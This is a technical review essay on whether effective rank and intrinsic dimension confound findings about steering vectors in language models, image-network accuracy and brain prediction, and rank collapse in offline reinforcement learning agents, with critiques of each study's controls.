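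The main measure of separation is a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two sets of activations. Alignment is the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation differences for individual pairs. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are needed to separate the two sets with a flat boundary. Intrinsic dimension is the TwoNN estimate for the differences. Each combination of dataset and layer is one data point in the correlations below.

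| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The signal-to-noise ratio keeps almost all of its correlation under either control, though its rank correlation is only 0.56 when controlling for dataset. Intrinsic dimension is much less consistent, correlating positively with steerability for the safety and truth datasets but negatively for the personality datasets in all six models.

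Bhattarai and Alhanai compared intrinsic dimension with the signal-to-noise ratio as a predictor but did not control for it. Their figures still limit how much it could explain. The ratio's partial correlation, controlling for intrinsic dimension, would be at least 0.68 in every model, however strongly the two predictors are correlated. Random error in the dimension estimates matters little, because the minimum would still be 0.67 at a reliability of 0.5. This argument covers only linear control, and it doesn't extend to effective rank, which they did not measure.

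Part of the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability comes from how the two are defined. The researchers added each steering vector at its original length, so a vector twice as long moves the activations twice as far for the same multiplier. Doubling the length quadruples the numerator of the ratio and, if the model responds roughly linearly, doubles steerability. But length doesn't explain all of the correlation. On the personality datasets, the full ratio correlated with steerability at 0.70 and 0.65 in the two Llama models, while squared length alone correlated at −0.03 and 0.12 (0.49 and 0.44 by rank).

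To find out why separation matters, they also built artificial activations containing a concept direction they had chosen. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction. This correlation is largely arithmetic, because with *n* pairs and independent noise the squared cosine is about 1 − 1/(*n* × ratio), and *n* was always 400. Intrinsic dimension correlated with the cosine at −0.42 overall, but at almost exactly zero among artificial datasets with the same width, number of active features and overlap between features. The ratio's correlation in that comparison was 0.92. This is the closest the study comes to holding dimension fixed, but it only tests whether the method recovers a direction, not whether steering works.

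### Choosing a layer

The discriminability index, d′, uses only the variance along the steering direction. It is the distance between the averages of the two sets, divided by their typical standard deviation along the line joining those averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that datasets with a higher d′ are easier to steer.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours in three models, with 22 candidate layers and five steering strengths. On multiple-choice questions, the layer with the highest d′ gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer. Trying the top three layers gave 97%, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. In free text, the top three gave 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the steering vector. But the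 position of a free-text example's activation along the steering line did not reliably predict whether steering would work on that example.

Whether d′ partly reflects dimension matters for explaining why steering works, but not for choosing a layer. If the variance within each set is equal in *k* directions, then d′ = √(2*k* × signal-to-noise ratio). With a ratio of 0.1, d′ is 2 when *k* is 20 and 4 when *k* is 80. Effective rank changes across layers, so it could account for some of the differences in d′ between them.

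*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) controlled for depth using the layer number, and its predictor still had a partial correlation of 0.507 with the effect of steering. This control removes only a linear trend, so it could miss much of the influence of a dimension that rises and then falls across layers.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation, across 50 behaviours, between the size of the average activation difference and how strongly the steered text showed the behaviour. That measure ignores how widely the activations spread, which may explain the result. Another possible explanation is that the study scored free text instead of multiple-choice answers.

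Neighbourhood density is another proposed predictor. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered models along directions from sparse autoencoders and recorded the smallest multiplier for each direction that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Directions with closer neighbours needed smaller multipliers. The rank correlation was −0.546 over 73 directions in Gemma-2-9B, and around −0.2 over 300 in Llama-3.1-8B. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering along one direction also activates similar ones nearby. They shuffled the densities among the directions to test whether the correlation could have arisen by chance, but this doesn't control for dimension. Local intrinsic dimension would be an obvious control, since controlling for it removed nearly all of the correlation between density and compression damage in sentence encoders.

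### Angles between steering vectors and side effects

Steering one behaviour usually changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured these changes for 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, humour and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each behaviour's steering vector came from about 50 pairs of prompts. In the three models, respectively, 52, 52 and 47 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to steer. The researchers applied each vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, sampled four responses per prompt at each strength, and had another language model rate every response on all 67 behaviours. Each entry in the resulting matrix of effects is the slope of one behaviour's rating against the strength of one steering vector, averaged over prompts.

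Between 33% and 50% of behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

If similar vectors had similar effects, the cosine between two steering vectors would predict how much steering one behaviour changes the other. The table shows how much of the variation in these side effects the cosines predicted for behaviours left out of the fit.

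| Cosine between steering vectors | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Top component removed | 6% | 23% | 3% |
| Whitened | 21% | 23% | 16–17% |
| Whitened, top component removed | under 1% | 3% | 3% |

Whitening used the variances of the model's unsteered activations. The top component is the direction the steering vectors most have in common. Removing it from the unmodified vectors revealed a relation in Gemma-3-12B but eliminated most of the one in Qwen. No version of the cosine is best in every model, so a researcher would have to measure the side effects first to know which one to use.

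None of these versions controls for effective rank. All the steering vectors in a model act on the same layer, and so on the same activation cloud, which means effective rank is the same for every pair of behaviours. The variance along each vector can differ, and whitening removes that difference before the angles are compared.

Steering every behaviour at the same layer may produce some of the relation. In a separate test on Gemma-3-4B, the researchers steered 26 behaviours, each at its own layer, and neither the unmodified nor the whitened cosine predicted any of the variation. The unmodified cosine had predicted 3.5% in a subset of the same size steered at a shared layer. The separate test also used fewer prompts, shorter responses and fixed strengths, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the layers.

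Cosines are also symmetric, so they can't show when steering towards A affects B differently than steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

A better method estimated how each steering vector would change the activations a few layers later, then applied a probe (a weighted sum of activations used to detect a behaviour) for each possible side effect. For new steering vectors, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the unmodified cosine. Its advantage in predicting whether an effect would be positive or negative was smaller and within the margin of error. Among the tenth of effects that each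 method predicted to be largest, it got 68% to 78% of the signs right, compared with 66% to 75% for the cosine.

A low cosine with the refusal direction is no evidence that a steering vector is safe, though this cosine is a common safety check. Its correlation with the vector's effect on refusal was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models, and the intervals exclude correlations above 0.19.

### Why the effect matrix needs a matched null

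The participation ratio of the effect matrix, which measures the dimensionality of the side effects rather than of the activations, is about 2.3 in all three models. This suggests that steering changes behaviour in only a few ways. One pattern, which runs from terse to elaborate responses, accounts for about 64% of the variance. That alone limits the participation ratio to 1/0.64², or about 2.4.

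Whether 2.3 is low depends on the participation ratio of a matrix without such patterns. A 52 × 52 matrix of independent random numbers has a participation ratio of about 26, not 52, for the same reason that small samples make effective rank too low. Some behaviours also respond more than others to any steering. Their columns dominate the spectrum, which lowers the participation ratio even if the effects within each column are random.

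The researchers allowed for this by shuffling the effects within each column, which preserves how sensitive each behaviour is and gave a participation ratio of about 11. Shuffling the whole matrix gave 22 to 25, which would have put the real value about ten times below the shuffled value instead of five. When they gave every behaviour equal variance, the participation ratio was 4.6 to 4.9, compared with roughly 24 to 26 after either kind of shuffle. Side effects therefore follow a small number of patterns. The rating method doesn't explain this, because ratings of unsteered text had a participation ratio of about 30.

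### Random directions with the same spectrum

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to transfer concept directions from one language to another. A simple method rotates one language's vectors to fit the other's. Park and colleagues' work on whitening suggested improving this method by whitening each language's vectors using the covariance of its unembedding vectors, finding the rotation, and then undoing the whitening.

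The test used matched-spectrum randomisation, which keeps the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix but replaces its principal directions with random ones, so every version of effective rank stays the same. Quigley's covariance-matched null keeps both the eigenvalues and the principal directions, and randomises the points.

Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real directions beat the simple rotation 50.3% of the time, and whitening with random directions beat it 51.0% of the time (*p* = 0.95). The real directions gave no detectable advantage. Acharya and colleagues attribute any benefit of whitening to the spectrum alone, but the benefit was very small, since both versions raised the cosine with the correct concept vector by only about 0.001.

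They also found that concept directions in the activations tend to lie where the unembedding vectors vary little. Their main score for this tendency was negative in all 17 models, but random directions scored below zero too, at −0.16 to −0.21 in the nine Qwen models. They compared a second measure with random directions in every model and found the tendency clear in 14 of the 17.

They then split each concept vector into a part along the top tenth of the principal directions and a part along the bottom tenth. They steered with each part separately and measured how much this raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well.

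| Model | Strength | High-variance part | Low-variance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | +4.6% | +2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | +383% | +223% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | +11% | +13% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | +18,000% | +59,000% |

High-variance steering did more harm in the first three models. The differences in the last two were not significant, although at strength 20 low-variance steering did far more harm in Qwen. Acharya and colleagues chose which strengths to highlight after seeing the results, so the sizes of the differences are less reliable than their direction.

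### Why variance along the direction must stay fixed

Acharya and colleagues suggest that high-variance directions carry more of the grammar. Another, simpler explanation is that steering along these directions changes the token scores more. Adding a vector of length 1 to the final activation changes the scores by an amount that grows with the square root of the unembedding variance along that vector. In Gemma-2-2B, the top tenth of directions hold 39.8% of this variance and the bottom tenth hold 1.6%, so a vector of the same length changes the scores about five times as much in the top tenth as in the bottom tenth. This calculation is only a rough guide to the experiment, which steered at earlier layers, but it shows why two steering vectors of equal length may not be comparable.

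The variance along the direction separating two sets of activations matters too. Suppose both sets have eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and their averages are 2 apart. Then d′ is 2/√8, or 0.71, if the averages differ along the first principal direction, and 2 if they differ along the last. Effective rank and the signal-to-noise ratio are the same in both cases, so controlling for effective rank would not remove the difference in d′.

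### The missing test

None of these studies tests steering with the effective rank of the activations held fixed by design. Only one holds effective rank fixed by design at all, and it does so for the unembedding vectors in a test of language transfer.

| Study | What it controls for or holds fixed | Control for effective rank or intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Layer or dataset | None in the language models |
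| Hundia and colleagues | Model and behaviour | None |
| *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* | Layer number | None |
| Khan and colleagues | Chance, by shuffling | None |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Steering layer, response length, random directions | None, but vectors in a model share one cloud |
| Acharya and colleagues | Spectrum of the unembedding vectors | Effective rank, in the language-transfer test only |

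The missing test would compare many datasets at one layer of one model, using steering vectors of equal length. It would correlate the signal-to-noise ratio with steerability while controlling for the logarithm of the participation ratio, intrinsic dimension, and the share of variance along the steering vector. The participation ratio should be calculated from activations centred within each set. Without centring, the participation ratio of the differences is almost a function of alignment, so controlling for it would remove the property under study. For example, if the noise has a participation ratio of 50, that of the differences is about 4 at an alignment of 0.7 and 14 at 0.5.

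Each steering vector also needs a comparison with random directions of the same length and variance. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three kinds of random direction, including some confined to the top eight principal directions, but none is designed to match the variance along the steering vector. Randomly flipping the signs of the vector's coordinates along the principal directions would preserve its length and variance exactly. With 38 datasets and three control variables, a partial correlation of zero would have a 95% interval of about −0.33 to 0.33, which is narrow enough to show whether a correlation near 0.74 remains after adjusting for those variables.

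## Image networks: dimension, accuracy and the prediction of brain activity

The studies described so far control for dimension. Others test whether networks perform better when their activations occupy more dimensions or fewer. For image networks, the answer depends on how researchers measure dimension. Low intrinsic dimension tends to go with high accuracy, but so does high effective rank. A similar disagreement arises when neuroscientists use these networks to predict brain activity.

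### Low intrinsic dimension and high accuracy

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues compared 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They applied TwoNN to the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its category scores, using about 2,000 of the training images. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet152 to 25 for AlexNet, in layers of 512 to 4,096 units. The estimates correlated at 0.94 with the error rate on test images, so networks with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate.

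Among the five ResNets, the correlation was 0.99, but deeper ResNets also tend to be more accurate, and the comparison doesn't control for depth or size.

A low effective rank doesn't explain the low estimates of intrinsic dimension. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18, but capturing 90% of the variance took about 200 principal components. For a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the estimate was about a hundred times higher and kept rising as Ansuini and colleagues added points.

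The sampling may explain part of the correlation with accuracy. With 2,000 images from 1,000 categories, a typical image has only one other image of its own category in the sample. An accurate network should place that image closer than the rest, which lowers the TwoNN estimate as near-duplicates do. A small effect would be enough, because the whole range of estimates from 25 down to 12 corresponds to a rise in the median distance ratio from 1.028 to 1.059. But the estimate for VGG-16 stayed stable as the number of images varied, which is hard to explain if same-category pairs are the main cause.

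Comparing the same network at different points in training avoids differences in architecture. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) summarises experiments in which the final layer's intrinsic dimension fell throughout training while test accuracy rose. With noisy training labels, dimension fell and accuracy rose at first, but both trends reversed as the network overfitted.

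### Effective rank across 52 classifiers

Yadav used the participation ratio, calling it effective dimension, and found a correlation of the opposite sign. Among 52 ImageNet classifiers, those with a higher participation ratio in the final layer before classification tended to be more accurate. With activations from CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was 0.64, rising to 0.75 after controlling for the logarithm of the number of parameters. With ImageNet images, the same control raised it from 0.50 to 0.67.

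The number of parameters is a weak control here. The VGG networks have 133 to 144 million parameters and accuracies of 69% to 74%, while the newer ConvNeXt networks have 29 to 198 million and reach 82% to 86%. The correlation could reflect the general improvement in architectures and training methods. Yadav also didn't control for layer width, which limits the participation ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.75 would be 0.59 to 0.85 if the 52 networks were independent. But they come from 13 families, and with 13 independent cases the interval would be 0.30 to 0.92.

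The study also reports that more accurate networks compress more, where compression is the logarithm of the final layer's participation ratio divided by the first layer's. This is compatible with the main finding, though the two seem to conflict. If accurate networks have a higher participation ratio in the final layer and still compress more, their first-layer ratio must be higher by an even larger factor, so the compression result partly reflects differences in early layers.

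### Noise raises dimension and lowers accuracy

To test for a causal effect, Yadav trained three networks on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the activations just before the classifier. Across 21 measurements, the change in participation ratio correlated with the change in accuracy at −0.94. The table gives the results at the highest noise level.

| Network | Participation ratio without noise | Rise with noise | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
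|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9.8 | 219 | −1.5 |
| ResNet34 | 9.2 | 217 | −1.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 10.0 | 666 | −75.7 |

The pooled correlation depends heavily on DenseNet121, which lost about 17 times as much accuracy as ResNet18 for each unit of participation ratio. Yadav attributes this steep loss to noise spreading through the network's skip connections, which pass each layer's output to later layers. But noise added just before the classifier has no later layers to spread through, so the loss remains unexplained.

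More importantly, the noise causes both changes. A linear classifier for ten categories computes ten weighted sums and picks the largest, and at most nine directions in the activation space affect which one is largest. ResNet18 has 512 coordinates at this point, so noise confined to the other 503 directions would greatly raise the participation ratio without changing any predictions. Noise spread evenly over all the coordinates falls mostly in those 503 directions, which would explain how ResNet18's participation ratio could rise more than twentyfold while its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

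Different kinds of noise also affected accuracy differently at the same dimension. In ResNet18, uniform noise and dropout, which sets random activations to zero, both raised the participation ratio to about 52. Accuracy fell by 0.86 points with dropout and by 0.43 points with uniform noise. Two runs with Gaussian noise never differed by more than 0.14 points at the same noise level, so the difference between dropout and uniform noise is probably not due to chance.

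Yadav then lowered the dimension by keeping only the leading principal components. In ResNet18, keeping 16 or nine components left accuracy almost unchanged, but keeping eight lowered it by about 3 points and keeping seven by about 5. The drop may begin at eight because the averages of ten categories span at most nine directions. None of the three networks gained more than 0.03 points from a lower dimension. If high dimension itself caused errors, lowering it should have improved accuracy, so this result counts against Yadav's claim that the two experiments are evidence of causation in both directions.

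The extra dimensions behind the correlation of 0.75 come from differences between trained networks and may carry information about the image, while those behind the correlation of −0.94 come from noise and carry none. The two correlations therefore don't measure the same causal effect.

### The number of categories may decide the sign

The sign of the correlation also varied between tasks when Yadav compared trained networks without adding noise. Among eight text encoders trained to classify sentiment, participation ratio correlated negatively with accuracy (−0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for the number of parameters).

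| Task | Categories | Participation ratio of the most accurate network | Participation ratio of the least accurate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 2 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Relation between two sentences | 3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

The number of categories may explain this. The averages of *k* categories span at most *k* − 1 directions, which is 1, 2 and 9 for these tasks, and in each task the most accurate network has the dimension closest to *k* − 1. As accuracy improves, dimension might fall toward that number in the text tasks and rise toward it on images. ImageNet's 1,000 categories allow 999 directions, so a positive correlation between dimension and accuracy there would also fit this explanation.

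This is only a conjecture, and one comparison counts against it. A ResNet18 with 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a participation ratio of 4.1, while the ResNet18 in the noise experiment, with 87% accuracy, had a ratio of 9.8. Yadav instead suggests that classifiers compress their activations, while models that generate text expand them because they must choose among tens of thousands of tokens. The evidence for text generators is a correlation of 0.69 between compression and the final participation ratio in 15 models. But compression is calculated from the final participation ratio, so some correlation is expected, and the analysis doesn't include accuracy.

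### Predicting the visual cortex

Neuroscientists test an image network as a model of the brain by showing the same images to the network and a subject, then fitting a regression that predicts the subject's neural responses from a layer's activations. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) did this for 568 layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNets. The brain data were recorded at 168 sites in macaques' inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region involved in recognising objects, while the animals viewed 3,200 images. Layers with a higher participation ratio predicted responses to new images better.

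Elmoznino and Bonner also held depth and width fixed by comparing only copies of the same layer trained in different ways, and the correlation remained strong. It also remained within each group when they separated untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without labels. Because they ran these two checks separately, differences between trained and untrained copies could still contribute to the within-layer correlation. Human brain scans gave similar results for a region that responds to objects. In monkeys, the correlation was weaker in earlier visual areas and absent in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

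A layer with more dimensions gives the regression more patterns to combine, and these are more likely to include the patterns in the neurons' responses. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that this would be true even if the brain's representation had few dimensions, so we can't infer the dimension of the visual cortex from their finding.

New categories were also easier to learn from layers with higher dimension, measured by participation ratio. The researchers took 50 categories absent from training, averaged the activations of 50 images in each, and assigned each new image to the category with the nearest average. A geometric explanation is that a category's points stray less towards another category when the dimension is higher. If the points fill a ball of radius 1, their typical distance from the centre in any one direction is 0.29 in 10 dimensions but 0.10 in 100. Elmoznino and Bonner suggest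 that low dimension may still be best for a fixed set of categories, such as ImageNet's.

They also warn against comparing participation ratios across very different architectures, because features such as normalisation layers can change the spectrum regardless of what the network has learned. Yadav's comparison of 13 families is open to this objection.

### A null result and the effect of averaging

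Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, analysed 516 layers from 32 networks. They found no strong correlation between the participation ratio and prediction error in any of four visual areas, including IT.

Much of the disagreement comes from one step in preparing the data. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each recording how strongly one feature appears at each position in the image. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each map to a single number before computing the participation ratio, while Canatar and colleagues kept every position. When Canatar and colleagues also averaged the maps, the relation reappeared, most clearly in IT and V4. But the averaged activations generally predicted neural responses less well, so averaging discards useful information.

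Elmoznino and Bonner still found a positive correlation without averaging, but it was weaker. The remaining difference may come from the choice of networks, since the other study included more varied architectures.

The two studies also computed the participation ratio on different images. Elmoznino and Bonner used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and Canatar and colleagues used the images from each brain experiment, of which there were only 135 for V1 and V2. The choice of images affects the result. In one ResNet50, variance was spread more evenly over directions in early layers for images of textures, but in later layers for images of objects. A network therefore has no single effective rank that can serve as a control in every experiment.

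### Why the spectrum does not determine the error

Canatar and colleagues explain their null result with a formula for the regression's expected error. The formula starts from the table of activations, which has one row per image. Principal component analysis breaks this table into patterns that each assign one number to every image. Pattern *i* has an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how much of the activations' variation the pattern accounts for. These eigenvalues are the spectrum, apart from centring and a constant factor.

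The next step is to measure *W*ᵢ, the share of the neurons' variation that follows the *i*th pattern. The shares add up to 1. They depend on the eigenvectors, which define the patterns, but not on the eigenvalues.

Suppose the researcher fits the regression on *p* images. The formula gives the fraction of pattern *i* that the regression still fails to predict, and the total error is the average of these fractions weighted by *W*ᵢ:

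*E*ᵢ = κ² / [(1 − γ)(*p*λᵢ + κ)²]

total error = Σ *W*ᵢ*E*ᵢ.

The quantities κ and γ are the same for every pattern. They follow from the eigenvalues, *p*, and the penalty α that the regression places on large weights:

κ = α + κ Σ λᵢ/(*p*λᵢ + κ), and γ = Σ *p*λᵢ²/(*p*λᵢ + κ)².

Because λᵢ appears in the denominator of *E*ᵢ, the regression learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. The error is low if the neurons follow those patterns and high if they follow the others. Effective rank depends only on the eigenvalues, so it doesn't measure which patterns the neurons follow.

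For example, suppose we fit the regression on 500 of 1,000 images with a negligible penalty. Network A has 100 strong patterns, each with an eigenvalue of 100, and 900 weak ones, each with an eigenvalue of 1, which gives a participation ratio of 119. The regression misses less than 0.1% of each strong pattern and 69% of each weak one. Network B has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, so its participation ratio is 1,000 and the regression misses half of every pattern.

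| Share of neural variance in A's strong patterns | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 27% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The network with the lower effective rank predicts brain activity better if more than about 27% of the neural variance lies along its strong patterns, and worse if less does. The correlation between effective rank and prediction quality across a set of networks could therefore be positive, negative or absent, depending on how alignment varies among them.

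The formula's predictions closely matched the errors of actual regressions, with an *R*² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.9 for V1 and V2. Canatar and colleagues also used the formula to calculate the error that would result from combining one network's eigenvalues with another's alignment shares. This control changes alignment while holding every version of effective rank fixed.

For IT, they combined the eigenvalues of a trained ResNet50 with the alignment of an untrained one, and vice versa. The trained network's alignment gave a much lower error with either set of eigenvalues, even though the two spectra were clearly different. The spectrum mattered more for V1, where the eigenvalues of early layers gave a lower error than those of late layers with either alignment. These combinations exist only in the calculation, but they show that effective rank alone can't account for the benefit of training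 in IT.

### Local dimension and the number of neighbours

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, used the Levina-Bickel estimator to measure the intrinsic dimension of ConvNeXt models' activations and compared the results with human brain scans. Models with lower dimension were more accurate on ImageNet and better at predicting activity in a brain region that responds to bodies. Their activations were also more similar to those of the most accurate model, as measured by how well a regression could predict one model's activations from the other's.

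The main analysis used 100 neighbours. The correlations were generally stronger with fewer neighbours, but weakened with many more, and some changed sign. Changing the number of neighbours could affect the estimator as well as the scale at which it measures dimension, so the researchers also took a random image and its 1,000 nearest neighbours and estimated dimension within that group. Within this group, the correlations stayed stable as the number of neighbours varied. They were weaker and less consistent for 1,000 images drawn at random from the whole set, so sample size doesn't explain the result. Two other estimators gave similar patterns.

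Yu and colleagues conclude that local dimension matters and global dimension does not. But their global measure is the same nearest-neighbour estimate with more neighbours, so the study doesn't test effective rank. The evidence for locality is weaker for brain prediction than for accuracy. When they compared architectures, they used the number of neighbours that had worked best earlier, which was 50 for accuracy but 1,000 for brain prediction. An appendix also describes the correlation between dimension and brain prediction as positive in all eight people scanned, which contradicts the main text.

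Model size is a likely confounder. The logarithm of the number of parameters correlated at −0.76 with local dimension and 0.95 with accuracy. If dimension and accuracy were related only through size, they would still correlate at about −0.72. Yu and colleagues don't control for size. They suggest that larger models do better because they have lower local dimension, which would make dimension a mediator, but their correlations are compatible with either explanation.

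### Dimension can affect which model appears to fit best

Fitting a regression also makes it harder to tell which network most resembles the brain or human judgment. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 image models and 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's activations to predict the judgments, then used each fitted model to generate artificial judgments with a realistic amount of inconsistency. Finally, they fitted all 20 original models to each artificial dataset and checked whether the model that had generated the data predicted it best.

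It did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of judgments. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the method works, but its errors systematically favoured some models over others. Avitan and Golan linked the errors mainly to how much the transformation had changed a model's geometry, and also to high effective dimension afterwards. A researcher who ranks networks by how well they fit could therefore choose the wrong one partly because of dimension. The test used behaviour instead of neural recordings, so it applies to the brain studies only by analogy.

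### Opposite signs and the choice of control

Effective rank can rise while intrinsic dimension falls, because a network can spread its category averages over more directions while the images within each category vary in fewer. Suppose 90% of the variance lies between category averages and 10% within categories, with each part spread evenly over its own set of directions. In a weak network, the averages occupy 20 directions and the images within a category vary in 30; in a strong network, these numbers are 99 and 10. The participation ratio rises from 24 to 109, while local intrinsic dimension falls from 30 to 10, provided there are enough images for most neighbours to come from the same category.

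This would reconcile the positive correlation with effective rank and the negative one with intrinsic dimension, but the studies also differ in their networks, images and layers. Ansuini and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They report that linear estimates of dimension did not reproduce their results, though they counted components rather than computing a participation ratio. Measuring both kinds of dimension on the same activations of the same networks would show whether the signs still differ.

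Controlling for the wrong dimension measure can strengthen a spurious finding. Suppose a geometric property correlates at 0.60 with effective rank and 0.20 with local intrinsic dimension, while accuracy correlates at 0.70 with effective rank and −0.50 with local intrinsic dimension. If the property is related to accuracy only through effective rank, the property and accuracy correlate at 0.42. Controlling for effective rank reduces this correlation to zero, but controlling for local intrinsic dimension raises it to 0.61.

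A researcher who doesn't know which dimension the property follows should therefore report the result with each control separately and with both together. Both estimates should come from the same images and the same form of the activations as the property, since averaging the feature maps alone made a correlation appear. For claims about predicting brain activity, the researcher should also measure alignment, because two networks with identical spectra can have very different prediction errors.

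## Training choices as a hidden cause of effective rank: game-playing agents and language models

Effective rank depends partly on training choices, so it can itself be confounded. Researchers have twice linked a collapse in effective rank to poor performance, first in game-playing agents and later in small language models. Both links weakened when other researchers varied the training settings more widely, because settings such as learning rate and batch size affect both effective rank and performance.

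### Rank collapse in agents trained on recorded play

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards. In deep Q-learning, or DQN, a network estimates the total future reward of each available action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The network's training target for an action is the reward that followed plus the value of the next situation, as estimated by an older copy of the network. Training a network partly on its own estimates is called bootstrapping. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed record of earlier play.

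In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported that effective rank in the last hidden layer drops steeply during training, and that performance usually drops with it. They defined effective rank as the number of largest singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of all singular values. On Atari games, it often ended between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. They argued that a network with low effective rank gives different situations similar activations, and so can't assign them different values. In a small grid world where the correct values were known, the activations became steadily worse at predicting those values as effective rank fell.

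Two experiments tested for causation. When the researchers replaced the bootstrapped targets with the rewards that agents later earned, effective rank no longer collapsed. They also added a training penalty equal to the square of the largest singular value minus the square of the smallest. On small sets of recorded play, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an algorithm designed for recorded data, in 11 of the 16. But when DQN agents played while learning, the penalty lowered their median performance by 11.5%. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the root cause.

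The gains can't be attributed to effective rank alone either. Halving every activation leaves effective rank unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty also pushes the network towards smaller activations. Smaller activations might themselves help training.

### A wider range of settings removes the correlation

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, tested whether low effective rank causes poor performance. They used the same 99% definition and evaluated agents on the small problems in bsuite, Atari games, and DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional environment where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and needs memory.

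They began with a causal diagram. In it, settings chosen before training, such as the architecture, learning rate and number of training steps, can influence both effective rank and performance. Conditions that develop during training, such as the size of the weights, can also influence both.

In a narrow comparison on Atari, with one algorithm, one batch size and a few learning rates, agents with higher effective rank tended to score higher. When the comparison included other models and many more settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed rank scored as well as the best agents in the narrow comparison, and some with high rank played badly. There was no strong correlation in DeepMind Lab either.

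Dead units explain much of the narrow result. Many networks use ReLU, a non-linear function that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A dead unit outputs zero for every input, so it adds no direction to the activation cloud. If 400 of 512 units are dead, effective rank can't exceed 112. Higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units, and the number of dead units correlated strongly with effective rank. Dead units also limit what the network can compute, so a high learning rate can lower both effective rank and performance.

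Across 256 combinations of settings on two games, effective rank correlated strongly with score in ReLU networks but not in networks with tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU. In the game Gravitar, ReLU agents with above-median effective rank scored 1.15 points higher than the rest on a normalised scale, while the difference for tanh agents was 0.19. The paper calls these differences average treatment effects. But the researchers sorted the agents by effective rank after training instead of setting it, so, as they acknowledge, whatever raised the rank could have caused the differences.

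### Raising effective rank without improving play

Gulcehre and colleagues also found several changes that raised effective rank or prevented its collapse without improving performance.

| Change | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| tanh instead of ReLU | 67 higher on average | No general improvement |
| Heavy weight on an extra training goal | No collapse | Worse |
| RMSProp instead of Adam as the optimiser | Higher | Worse |
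| Copying recorded actions instead of Q-learning | Higher | Worse |

The extra goal was to give altered copies of the same image similar activations. The researchers compared RMSProp and Adam, two rules for adjusting the weights, in agents that learned from another agent's play.

These results show that raising effective rank isn't enough to improve an agent, but they don't rule out an effect, because every change also altered something besides rank. For example, a heavily weighted extra goal could make the network worse at estimating rewards and cancel any benefit of a higher rank. Kumar and colleagues' penalty also altered more than rank, so it has the same weakness as evidence that a higher rank helps.

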